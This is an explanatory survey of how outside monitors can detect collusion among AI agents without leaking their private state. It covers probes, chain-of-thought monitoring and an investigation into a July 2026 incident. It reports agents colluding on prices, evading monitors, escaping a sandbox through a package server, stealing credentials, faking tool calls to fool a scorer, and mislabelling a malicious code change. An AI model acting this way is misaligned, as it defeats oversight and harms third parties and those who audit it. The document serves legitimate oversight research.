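# Giving outside monitors a view of AI agents' private state without passing it on to the agents

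## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by taking actions, such as sending messages, running software or setting prices. Today it is usually a large language model with access to tools. Many systems contain several agents, and often each one holds information that the others must not have. An overseer has to look at that information to tell whether the agents are colluding, but anything the overseer sees can leak back to the agents and help them collude.

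Suppose two agents, A and B, set prices for competing sellers on an online marketplace. Each round, each agent privately plans a high or a low price. If both choose high, both sellers earn more and shoppers pay more. If only one chooses high, the other seller gets most of the sales. Neither agent can see the other's plan, but an outside monitor who works for neither seller reads both plans and the reasoning behind them. If the monitor keeps its notes in a folder that A can open, A can learn B's planned price before settling on its own, which the marketplace meant to prevent.

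Competitors have to stay apart because knowing one another's moves lets them sustain a price agreement. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, list the conditions under which human cartels last: a small group that meets repeatedly and can observe one another, high stakes, high barriers to entry, a way to detect and punish cheating, and weak outside scrutiny. Antitrust practitioners often recommend sealed bids for this reason, since a cartel member can then undercut the agreed price and win the contract before the others notice. The European Commission applied the same logic to container shipping in 2016, when it made the companies stop publishing non-binding announcements of future prices. Reviewers of the same manuscript need separation for a different reason. Their agreement counts as two opinions only if neither read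 the other's verdict first. Poker and bridge need it because hidden hands are part of the game.

A monitor that, like the agents, could not read other agents' private state would be close to useless. A high price from A does not prove collusion, because A's seller may have expensive stock. The evidence of collusion is in how A's reasons fit with B's, so the monitor has to read both. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) treats detection as a joint inference over all the agents, since the monitor does not know in advance which of them are colluding. Among n agents there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more, which means one group for two agents, 1,013 for ten and over a million for twenty.

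Innocent groups can also appear to be colluding. The test set in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) contains agents that coordinate honestly over a private channel, agents that refuse an instruction to collude, and groups whose members favor the same choice because of openly visible costs. A monitor cannot distinguish these cases from collusion by the final decision alone.

### Collusion and the two meanings of monitoring

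Collusion is coordination between agents, with or without explicit communication, that serves them or their owners against the purpose of the system or the interests of others. Researchers define it differently. In 2023, Foxabbott and colleagues proposed that agents collude against a victim if they act to benefit jointly at the victim's expense. They deliberately left out secrecy and intention because, they argue, the harm is the same without them. Rose and colleagues object that applying this definition still requires knowing what each agent counts as a benefit, and that it is unclear whether language models have coherent preferences. They also point out that the harm in the 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident fell on an outside company, and no agent ended up worse off.

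Their own definition requires that the agents in the group have communicated, possibly through intermediaries or just by watching one another's past actions, and that each of them then takes an action that an outside party has classed as harmful. Ideally one would also show that the communication caused the action, but that requires rerunning the episode with the messages removed, which is often impossible. In practice they settle for correlation, which produces some false positives. For example, two agents that talked about something harmless and then misbehaved independently may count as colluders.

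In game theory, "monitoring" refers to what the players can observe of each other's moves, while in security it refers to a separate party with sensors on the players. The security sense fits a monitor, or overseer, which is a person, organisation or program that watches the agents and is not one of them. A third-party monitor also belongs to neither the agents' owners nor their developer.

The cartel conditions above involve both senses, because collusion lasts when members can watch each other well and outsiders can watch them only poorly. An overseer helps outsiders see what the members are doing. If its notes leak to the members, they can also see each other better, and the overseer could easily help the cartel more than it hinders it.

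### Private state and who may see it

Private state is whatever one agent holds and the others should not see. For agent B it includes the following.

| Kind of private state | In the two-seller example |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The seller's order never to go below a certain price |
| Data | What the seller paid for its stock |
| Memory | B's notes on earlier rounds |
| Written reasoning (chain of thought) | The text B's model produces before it decides |
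| Planned action | High or low, before the price goes up |
| Internal activations | The numbers inside B's model while it writes |

People can't interpret raw activations by looking at them, so researchers train activation probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations as input, instead of the text, and estimates, for example, whether the model is being deceptive.

A monitor has a privileged view when it can see the private state of several agents at once, which no agent can do. Some privileged views include more than others. The monitor in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* gets every public message and the activations behind it, but not the agents' instructions, the colluders' private channel, or the number of colluders. The monitor in the two-seller example sees much more, because it reads plans and reasoning.

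Several parties might have such a view. The operator of the marketplace, or of the agents, usually has the logs. The developer that trained the model can reach its activations. An outside auditor or regulator needs one of them to give them access. Another AI can also have the view. Idowu and colleagues propose overseer agents that have no stake in the main task and can slow the other agents down, force them to randomise or call in a human. They also propose independent outside audits and a rule that the team tuning agents for performance should not control the thresholds for detecting collusion. When the agents belong to different owners, as A and B do, no single owner can grant the whole view, and privacy becomes a separate obstacle to oversight.

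### The return path

A return path is any route by which what the monitor sees reaches an agent, directly or by inference. The simplest is a record the agent can read. Idowu and colleagues want platforms to log prompts, replies, timestamps, bids, tool calls and every read or write to memory, and they warn that evasion gets worse if agents can read their own behavioural logs. Interventions are also return paths, because a blocked price or a warning depends on what the monitor saw, and A may be able to infer what that was. Training is a slower path: if a developer penalises agents based on the monitor's findings, later versions of those agents are shaped in part by what the monitor catches. Advice can be more direct than any of these, for instance when a pricing service that has seen both sellers' plans recommends a price to each. People can also pass on information, for instance when an analyst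 who has read B's plan talks to A's owner.

Information can also leak through a covert channel, a means of communicating through something not meant for that purpose, such as a shared cache or the timing of replies. Designers have roughly two kinds of defence against all these routes. An information barrier is a technical or organisational separation that stops information on one side from reaching the other. Delayed release lets the monitor see information at once, while agents or the public see it only after a fixed time. A delay matters to colluders because it can lengthen the detection lag, the time before they can see that one of them has broken the arrangement. Whether a longer lag hurts them depends on the payoffs from their repeated dealings.

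### Measuring a leak in bits

Information theory supplies a unit for how much gets through. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For a question whose answer is "yes" with probability p, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

h₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The tutorial *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (2026) explains entropy as the average surprise in a coin flip, which is zero for a coin that always lands heads and one bit for a fair coin. If B goes high in half of all rounds, its plan has an entropy of 1 bit. If B goes high nine times out of ten, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. A leak would then reveal less, because A could guess "high" every time and seldom be wrong.

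Mutual information is how much, in bits, seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the notation of *Towards a Unification of Logic and Information Theory* (2023), it is I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), the uncertainty about X before seeing Y minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose B chooses between two plans by a fair coin flip, and the marketplace shows A a status light that matches B's plan nine times in ten, whichever plan B chose. A's uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.47, so the light conveys about 0.53 bits a round, or about 53 bits over a hundred independent rounds. A light that is right half the time conveys nothing, but one that is right only one time in ten also conveys about 0.53 bits, because A can infer the opposite of what it shows.

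*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) defines leakage as the mutual information between an agent's private state and the message it sends. Honest messages also leak, because an agent can hardly do its job without revealing something, so the paper also measures how much more the agent reveals than a prescribed honest sender would. The same subtraction makes sense for a monitor. Agent A already knows its own plan and has watched agent B for many rounds, so only what the monitor's outputs add to that knowledge should count as the monitor's leakage.

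If an alert depends on B's private state only through the monitor's record, it cannot carry more information about B than the record does (the data processing inequality). The most a monitor can leak is therefore small if it stores one line per round and very large if it stores B's full reasoning. Noninterference, the strictest standard available, requires that nothing one party can observe changes when another party's secrets change. If B switched its next price from high to low, everything A receives through the monitor would have to stay the same. The number of bits leaked does not measure the damage, though, because the single bit that reveals B's next price is worth more to A than pages of B's reasoning about shipping costs.

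### Evidence that agents collude

This problem matters only if agents take the opportunity. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a framework first released in February 2026, tests whether they do. It gives a team of language-model agents a cooperative task with an explicit joint score. In one environment, modelled on the ticket-tracking software Jira, agents act as engineers who divide up work. All agents see how much effort each task takes and how urgent it is, but each agent's skills, free hours and costs are private. The agents talk for several rounds, then each claims one task or skips, and duplicate claims lower the score. The other environments involve hospital patients and meeting schedules.

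Because the score is explicit, the researchers can compute each agent's regret, which is the reward it could have had by changing only its own choice minus the reward it got. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside. If the members' regret averages 1 point and the others' averages 4, the advantage is 3. As a second measure, a language model reads the conversations and scores them for collusion from 0 to 5.

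In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues opened a private channel between two randomly chosen agents, without changing the prompts or anything else and without hinting that the pair should scheme. They compared the results with a control in which all the agents talked on one public channel, and repeated this across nineteen models. The pair's advantage rose in eleven of them. The researchers call this unprompted collusion, and it is their main finding.

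An increase in eleven of nineteen models is weak evidence that the channel has an effect, because chance alone would produce a result at least that high about a third of the time. Across models, the average gain in advantage was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true gain could well be zero. The conversation score did rise reliably, by 0.51 (interval 0.35 to 0.71), but that is modest on a five-point scale, and one of the paper's examples of an unprompted private message is an agent proposing to avoid duplicate work. The design also cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel. A follow-up on GPT-4.1-mini with fifty random set-ups did find a significant gain in actions, though the researchers had picked that model because its earlier results already looked bad.

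With a prompt to maximise the pair's joint reward, fifteen of the nineteen models gained advantage, and fifteen showed a rise of at least one point in the conversation score. Even then, agents often planned in text to collude but went on to choose ordinary actions. The risk is therefore real when someone gives agents a reason to collude, but it is still uncertain otherwise.

One of the paper's remedies is itself a return path. An AI monitor, running the same model as the agents, read the private channel and reported any coalition planning on the public board. Over forty paired runs with agents instructed to collude, the average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. Public reporting worked there because the team shared a goal, and teammates outside the coalition were entitled to know what two colleagues had arranged. Between A and B, a public note summarising what the sellers' agents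 had planned would leak their private state.

Funders have started asking for work on this problem. In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offered grants of up to $1 million for research on large populations of agents deployed by different actors, with awards due in autumn 2026. The foundation's brief on oversight, *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, describes collusion as a risk of whole populations, which methods designed for single agents may not catch. The foundation wants ways to detect collusion from partial observations, ideally with privacy-preserving tools, and interfaces that make agents' relationships and decisions legible to human overseers. Under a separate heading, it asks for "information design", or tools for deciding "what to reveal to which agents". For a monitor that raises alarms, detecting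 collusion and deciding what to reveal are the same task, because every alarm reveals something to whoever can see it.

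## What a view of private state shows that messages do not

A monitor can read every message an agent sends and still not know how much private information the messages carry. Suppose agent B, a seller, gets its stock cheaply half the time and keeps the cost private. Each round, B also posts a delivery notice that says "ships today" half the time and "ships tomorrow" the other half. If the notices are unrelated to the cost, they carry zero bits about it. If B posts "ships today" exactly when the stock was cheap, agent A learns a full bit every round. A monitor that reads only the notices sees the same even split in both cases. Reading more notices doesn't help, because the monitor needs to see the cost alongside each notice to tell the cases apart.

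### The limits of auditing messages

Pandey and colleagues turn this problem into a theorem. They give the auditor generous knowledge: the exact distribution of messages and of private states, how an honest sender would behave, and how the receiver acts on each message. The auditor lacks only a trusted record of which private state lay behind which message. The leakage can then be anything from zero up to

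G = H(S) + H(Z) − min H(S,Z),

where S is the private state, Z is the message, and the minimum runs over every way of pairing states with messages that keeps both distributions as they are. For the delivery notices, G is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If "ships today" appeared two times in three, G would fall to 0.459 bits, because a lopsided message can't track a fair coin perfectly. Checking each round separately would understate the risk, though. Over two such rounds an agent that can't see ahead could leak up to 1.099 bits, which is more than twice 0.459. The auditor can be sure of the amount only if the private state or the message never varies.

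Knowing what the messages are for doesn't let an auditor detect a leak either. In the paper's main example, an agent reads incident reports and assigns each to one of 16 equally likely routes. Each report also contains a private yes-or-no field, set by a fair coin flip that has no bearing on the route. The agent's message consists of the route and one spare binary digit. An honest sender fills the spare digit at random, so its messages carry only the route's log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information about the private state. A leaky sender copies the private field into the spare digit, so its messages carry 5 bits. Both senders route every incident correctly and produce each of the 32 possible messages equally often. An auditor that knows the correct route for every incident still can't tell the two senders apart, however many messages it collects.

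An auditor who also sees the private field can tell the leaky sender from the honest one. The leaky sender's digit always matches the field, while the honest sender's digit matches half the time, so a single mismatch proves that the sender is honest. If the auditor guesses "leaky" whenever the two match, it is right three times in four after one message. After ten messages, guessing "leaky" only if all ten match would be wrong about once in 2,000 tries. An auditor with the full private state for every message can calculate the leakage exactly, but a receiver that shares a secret key with the sender may still learn more than the calculated amount.

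Pandey and colleagues also tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Their leaky version let an outsider recover a private bit in all 8,192 test rounds while routing 98.60% of incidents correctly, compared with 98.90% for the honest version. Monitors that examined the structure, characters and predictability of the text did no better than guessing. Monitoring messages therefore leaves a gap that only a view of private state, or a tight restriction on what agents may write, can close. But leaking is not the same as colluding, and the theorem covers only what messages reveal. To find out whether a view of private state helps catch collusion, researchers need to test monitors on agents that collude.

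### Activation probes

Most tests of probes report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen colluding case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A monitor can have a high AUROC and still raise too many false alarms to be usable.

Rose and colleagues trained probes on 50 committee scenarios in which four agents vote between two options. In half the runs, two of the agents first agree in a private channel to push the worse option. The probe scores each agent, and a rule then combines the four scores, for example by taking the highest, or by subtracting the average of the bottom two from the average of the top two. On all four open-weight models they tested, the method reached an AUROC of 1.00 on subject areas left out of training.

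They then applied the same probes, without retraining, to blackjack games in which one agent counts cards and signals the count to a partner through ordinary-looking table talk. The pair invented a new code for each of the twenty games. For signals hidden in text like this, activations gave a far better view than messages did. The best rule on each model scored 0.99 to 1.00, while Claude models that read only the transcript couldn't tell these games from honest ones without examples of such codes. When Claude Sonnet was given examples from the probes' training data, it caught 11 of the 20.

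The probes did much worse when nobody had told the agents to collude. In a third-party test, two agents had to judge each other's work, but a software bug cut their messages too short for a proper check. Sometimes they approved the work anyway, and Rose and colleagues counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. Three of their five methods scored no better than guessing, and the best reached 0.73. Agents mentioned the collusion in their justifications or reflections in only 2 of the 229 rounds. The researchers concede that some of these agents may have used poor judgement rather than colluded.

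The committee results have a more basic weakness. Every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could get a perfect score just by recognising the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman test for this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* In their committees, three to eight agents talk for four rounds and then vote. Some agents, the decliners, receive the colluders' instruction word for word, plus a sentence saying they have decided not to follow it.

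The probe recipe from Rose and colleagues could not tell colluders from decliners (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman's own version of another published detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of decliners. They then trained a better probe, with decliners among its honest examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.00). When they removed the instruction and the private messages from the agents' context and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. Like the earlier detectors, the better probe had mostly been detecting the instruction, along with the sentence about declining. On a code-review task and on two other models, the AUROC without the instruction was between 0.75 and 0.80, so the probe still relied mostly on the instruction, but to a lesser extent.

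The edited context may have been unlike anything in the probe's training data, which could by itself have lowered the score. But a comparison using unedited contexts supports the same conclusion. The probe flagged 90% of the colluders who acted on their instruction, and still flagged 59% of those who never did.

Timing also inflated the earlier results. Rose and colleagues scored each committee after its vote, when the outcome was already in the record. At that point, a simple rule that flags any committee with a vote for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.990 without any AI. This rule can't be applied before the vote, and AI judges that read the public discussion drop from 0.97 to 0.67. Mohsin and Rahman therefore score every attempt before the vote, including failed ones. They also tested how well message length, speaking order, message count and committee size identify colluders.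 These four features separate colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.88, but barely separate them from decliners (0.54).

The decision to collude leaves a faint trace in the activations. The researchers gave agents the collusion instruction, told them that going along was up to them, and trained a probe to separate those who joined from those who refused. Both groups had the same instruction, so the probe could not use it to tell them apart. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.73 on colluders and decliners after the instruction was gone, and more training examples did not improve it. Its worst false alarms came from agents that were coordinating honestly in private.

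In another test, the researchers trained the goal of colluding into some agents' weights, and no prompt mentioned collusion. The probe that responds mainly to instructions separated these agents from honest ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995). But it also raised false alarms on 21% to 28% of honest groups, because the threshold from the earlier task no longer fitted. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding groups. A probe could therefore help find a goal that a compromised or badly trained agent has picked up, provided the operator first resets the threshold on honest traffic.

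### Private notes and written reasoning

Text is much easier to interpret than activations, and in a pricing case it may contain the most important evidence. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that collusion depends on how sellers would react to each other, which prices alone can't show. If sellers A and B both charge a high price, they have a cartel only if B would respond to a price cut by A with cuts of its own that make A's cut unprofitable. Even B's planned price for the next round doesn't show whether B would do this. A private note such as "if A drops, match it for five rounds" would be good evidence. Without one, the monitor would have to arrange a price cut and watch what B does.

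Agents don't necessarily write such notes. *Oversight is Not Compliance*, which Anto and Vazquez presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes a repeated pricing game between two sellers under a simulated antitrust regulator. Depending on the condition, the regulator only logged what the agents did, asked for one revision, or vetoed prices. The researchers compared each agent's private notes, its public justification, and a structured flag in which it disclosed its own conduct.

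Sometimes an agent's public justification left out strategy that appeared in its notes, a pattern Anto and Vazquez call cosmetic compliance. In those cases, a monitor learns something from reading the notes. In others, the notes didn't reveal the strategy either. The researchers infer from regularities in the notes that GPT-5.4 mini treated the regulator's cap as a limit to stay just under, while DeepSeek-Chat V3 treated it as a target to exceed. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about the regulator's intervention as its own discovery about the market, which a monitor could easily mistake for ordinary business reasoning.

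The disclosure flag was the clearest of the three channels across models, more informative even than private notes, though none of the channels was reliable. Anto and Vazquez attribute the unreliability to agents writing everything for their own purposes and not for an auditor. The flag is a form, so agents filling it in are at least answering a direct question about what the auditor wants to know. But it works only if the agent answers honestly, so it would probably be the first channel to fail against an agent with a reason to hide something.

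Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, looked at whether written reasoning matches what pricing agents actually do. They ran nine language models through 300 rounds of a pricing game in which every agent sees its rival's last price. They scored collusion as

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

so that 0 is ordinary competition and 1 is a perfect cartel. With two sellers, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the cartel price about 1.92. A separate model extracted the causal claims in each agent's reasoning, such as "my rival's price affects mine". Lee and Park compared these claims with the dependencies that statistical tests found in the prices, demand and profits.

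The most collusive model stated its cooperative intent accurately but gave a poor account of what drove its prices. With three sellers, GPT-5's stated reasoning matched its behaviour better than any other model's, yet it still kept prices above the competitive level. Lee and Park conclude that monitoring the chain of thought can't serve as a safeguard on its own.

The results support a narrower claim: accurate reasoning is not evidence that an agent is innocent, so a monitor has to judge what the reasoning contains as well as whether it is true. The study measured whether the reasoning was faithful, but did not test how many collusive runs a monitor would catch by reading it. A model that openly writes that it intends to cooperate on price should be easy to catch. The test with three sellers is also coarse, because it checks which rivals an agent mentions in at least 5 of the 300 rounds,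 and competing sellers watch one another's prices too.

Reasoning can also mislead the monitor. Research reported in Science News suggests that monitors can miss bad behaviour when little except the AI's reasoning would reveal it (Brodsky, *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, 2026). Collusion often fits this description, because a high price or a vote for the worse option looks ordinary by itself. The problem may be growing, as tests before deployment indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

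### The July 2026 incident

An incident in July 2026 suggests what agents' reasoning can reveal when they make little effort to hide it. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on its models in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents used Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, as an improvised message board. They then broke out to the internet through it and compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI estimates that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since deployed would have paged its security team "more than a day before" the breach.

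The dates in the report are consistent with this. Some agents had reached the public internet through Artifactory in May, but the events that led to the breach began on July 8, when agents working on the cybersecurity tests gained internet access. The next day, two of them took control of the machine that hosted their sandbox, and one of the two also got around the network controls. On July 10, an agent posted 14 Hugging Face credentials on the message board. The breach ran from July 11 to July 13, but OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until July 19. A monitor would therefore have had at least three days of misbehaviour to catch before the breach, and an alert by July 10 would have come about nine days before OpenAI noticed.

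An earlier warning would not necessarily have stopped the agents. On June 27 a security tool had already raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. The responders traced the activity to the same kind of evaluation and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. After the server failed on July 4, OpenAI took it offline, revoked credentials and blocked the weak points it had found, and the evaluations resumed on July 7. The leaders of the incident response did not understand at the time what the message board meant. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, a rule that might have made more difference than the monitor.

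It is also unclear how much of the benefit would have come from seeing private state. The agents' messages in May were plain notes in shared files, such as a request for another agent to upload a missing file, and anyone reading that server could have found them. OpenAI reports that auto-review, a system that checks actions needing special permission, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. But OpenAI made this estimate about its own monitor after it knew what had happened, and it gives no false-alarm rate. The agents' private reasoning would have shown intent as well. In May, one agent had worked out that agents in other environments might have the file it needed and that it could reach them by leaving a note.

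Better evidence comes from a case where the monitor was running at the time. An OpenAI agent used DNS, the internet's address system, to reach an external chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Rein (2026) links to this case in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*. Rein argues that recent incidents left so much evidence in reasoning and logs because current models are still relatively bad at concealing misbehaviour. A monitor that depends on this weakness may stop working as models improve.

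### What each view catches when false alarms must be rare

The most useful comparison comes from Mohsin and Rahman, who ran many kinds of monitor on the same committees. They scored 1,000 collusion attempts before the vote and set each monitor to raise an alarm in at most 1% of 1,900 episodes without collusion, including episodes where agents declined to collude or coordinated honestly.

| What the monitor reads | Type of monitor | Attempts caught at 1% false alarms |
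|---|---|---|
| Public messages | Classifier using only each agent's stated position | 5% |
| Public messages | Word-count classifier | 20% |
| Public messages | Best AI judge | 25% |
| Instructions and private messages | Word-count classifier | 49% |
| Activations | Probe built with the recipe of Rose and colleagues | 6% |
| Activations | Probe trained on free choices | 45% |
| Activations | Probe trained with decliners as honest examples | 86% |

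Monitors of public messages do badly mainly because the messages contain little evidence. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. The best probe caught 77% of these silent attempts, while the classifier based on stated positions caught none. Mohsin and Rahman present that classifier as the best possible monitor of what agents argue in public, but other text monitors can do better. Their own AI judge caught five times as many attempts overall, presumably by picking up on tone or wording. Most of the silent attempts failed, and only 19% of the successful attempts were silent, so a text monitor misses less of the harm than the 57% suggests.

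The 86% should be read with similar caution, because that probe responds mostly to the instruction. A monitor with access to the agents' instructions could read them directly, and a capable reader would surely do better than the word-count classifier's 49%. The best figure so far for detecting the decision itself is 45%. Agents that know about the monitor are also harder to catch. When the researchers warned all the agents about it and told the colluders to evade it, one version of the best probe caught 55%, down from 87%, although resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

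Rose and colleagues also report results at a 1% false-alarm rate. On one model, their best rule caught 38% of colluding groups in new kinds of task, such as sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation, and 100% in the blackjack games. The new tasks had only 36 honest runs and the blackjack games had 20, too few to measure a 1% rate. A monitor with no false alarms in 20 honest runs could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14%.

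When agents collude openly, their messages can reveal more than their private state. On published episodes in which agents discussed their collusion in the shared channel, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than guessing, while a word-count classifier reached an AUROC of 0.89. An operator would therefore want to check the messages for open collusion and the instructions for orders to collude. Probes would mainly help when the operator can't see the instructions or when the goal is in the model's weights. There is no comparable figure for written reasoning, because Lee and Park measured faithfulness and OpenAI gives only the timing of an alert.

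Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high if collusion is rare. Suppose one discussion in 1,000 involves an attempt, and a monitor covers 100,000 discussions. The best probe would catch 86 of the 100 attempts and raise 999 false alarms, so about 8% of its alarms would be real. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the same probe would catch 70 attempts and raise about 100 false alarms. The probe trained on free choices would catch 24 attempts at that rate. Someone would have to investigate every alarm, and most of the private state they opened would belong to agents that had done nothing wrong.

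## How outside investigators get access to agents' private reasoning

After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI let three outside investigators examine how its agents had behaved. This is the most detailed public example of outside access to agents' private reasoning. Two of the investigators came from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between July 29 and August 16. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use, by their estimate.

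### What the investigators could see

OpenAI gave the investigators two sets of records. The first came from the agents' main message board and had 1.2 million entries, which the investigators pieced together into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The second contained about 1,300 transcripts, each showing one agent's actions and raw chain of thought.

With both the messages and the private reasoning, investigators could match a message to the reasoning of the agent that wrote it and of the agents that read it. In one exchange, an agent had found email credentials on a hacked machine and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for consent. A second agent reasoned that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access) and vetoed it. The first agent's reasoning shows that it dropped the plan because of the veto. The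 messages alone would have shown the request and the refusal, but not whether the refusal had any effect.

The agents' private reasoning also changed the explanation of the attack. Most of the roughly 700 agents that joined it seem to have wanted clues about how an automated scorer worked. They had already worked out how to generate correct answers, but they believed the scorer would reject any answer obtained by cheating. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, had said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal test solutions. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but the investigators found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none did.

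What the investigators could see depended on which transcripts OpenAI gave them. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion, a method that would tend to overrepresent attackers. After they reported that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that because of gaps in the transcripts, the set captured a bit over 90% of the activity.

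Agents had also tampered with some of the evidence by faking tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The fakes the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. The agents were trying to fool the scorer and showed no sign of trying to alter their chains of thought, so in this incident the reasoning was probably more trustworthy than the record of actions.

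### What the terms allowed

The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned, whether they collaborated and whether they hid their actions. It excluded questions about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts were from July 7 or later. That left out the agents' earlier message boards and their continued attacks on OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

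The investigators could ask for data and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, and the investigators paraphrased others. This limit didn't affect what they could read, but it means the public has to trust their paraphrases on questions of intent, where exact wording can matter a lot. METR states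 that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

### AI agents as analysts

Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person more than thirty years of full-time work.

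The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI raised the usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could properly check. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

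The analysts also tended to take the side of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face and had labelled it as routine diagnostics. The analyst that wrote this up didn't make clear that it was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. GPT-5.6 Sol itself powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have.

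### The dispute over independence

Readers who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong objected to these terms. One argued that the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow, and that having a model analyse its own kind would fail completely if the models were scheming together. Another objected to calling the work independent, since OpenAI could redact the report and refuse to invite the investigators back. That commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom given to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air crashes, and suggested that legislation should require this after serious incidents.

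Another commenter defended OpenAI, pointing out that the company had twice let the team return for more data. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, called the data and interviews "an excellent precedent" in a summary.

The objection to the scope is the most convincing, because METR had asked for more. As The Decoder reported in July, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, and search the training data for similar incidents. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. The August team got transcripts and interviews, but not the main model or the training data. It could check whether its records were complete for the agreed period, but that check could not show what had happened outside that period. In a September letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts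 on an abandoned German website by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. The office asked whether OpenAI had given the investigators any data about that site.

The objection about editorial control is harder to assess. The published report is embarrassing for OpenAI, which suggests the company didn't use its redaction right to hide the main findings. But only the investigators and OpenAI know what the report would have included without that right.

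### Other terms METR has worked under

Developers have accepted outside scrutiny on less restrictive terms. For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. The companies had no right to approve the final report, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the campaign newsletter Secure AI Now. The report assessed risks across whole companies, so none of them had to open its records of a particular embarrassing incident.

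According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), information about the models' architecture showed that none of the companies' best models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. METR concluded that monitoring the written reasoning was likely to work. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

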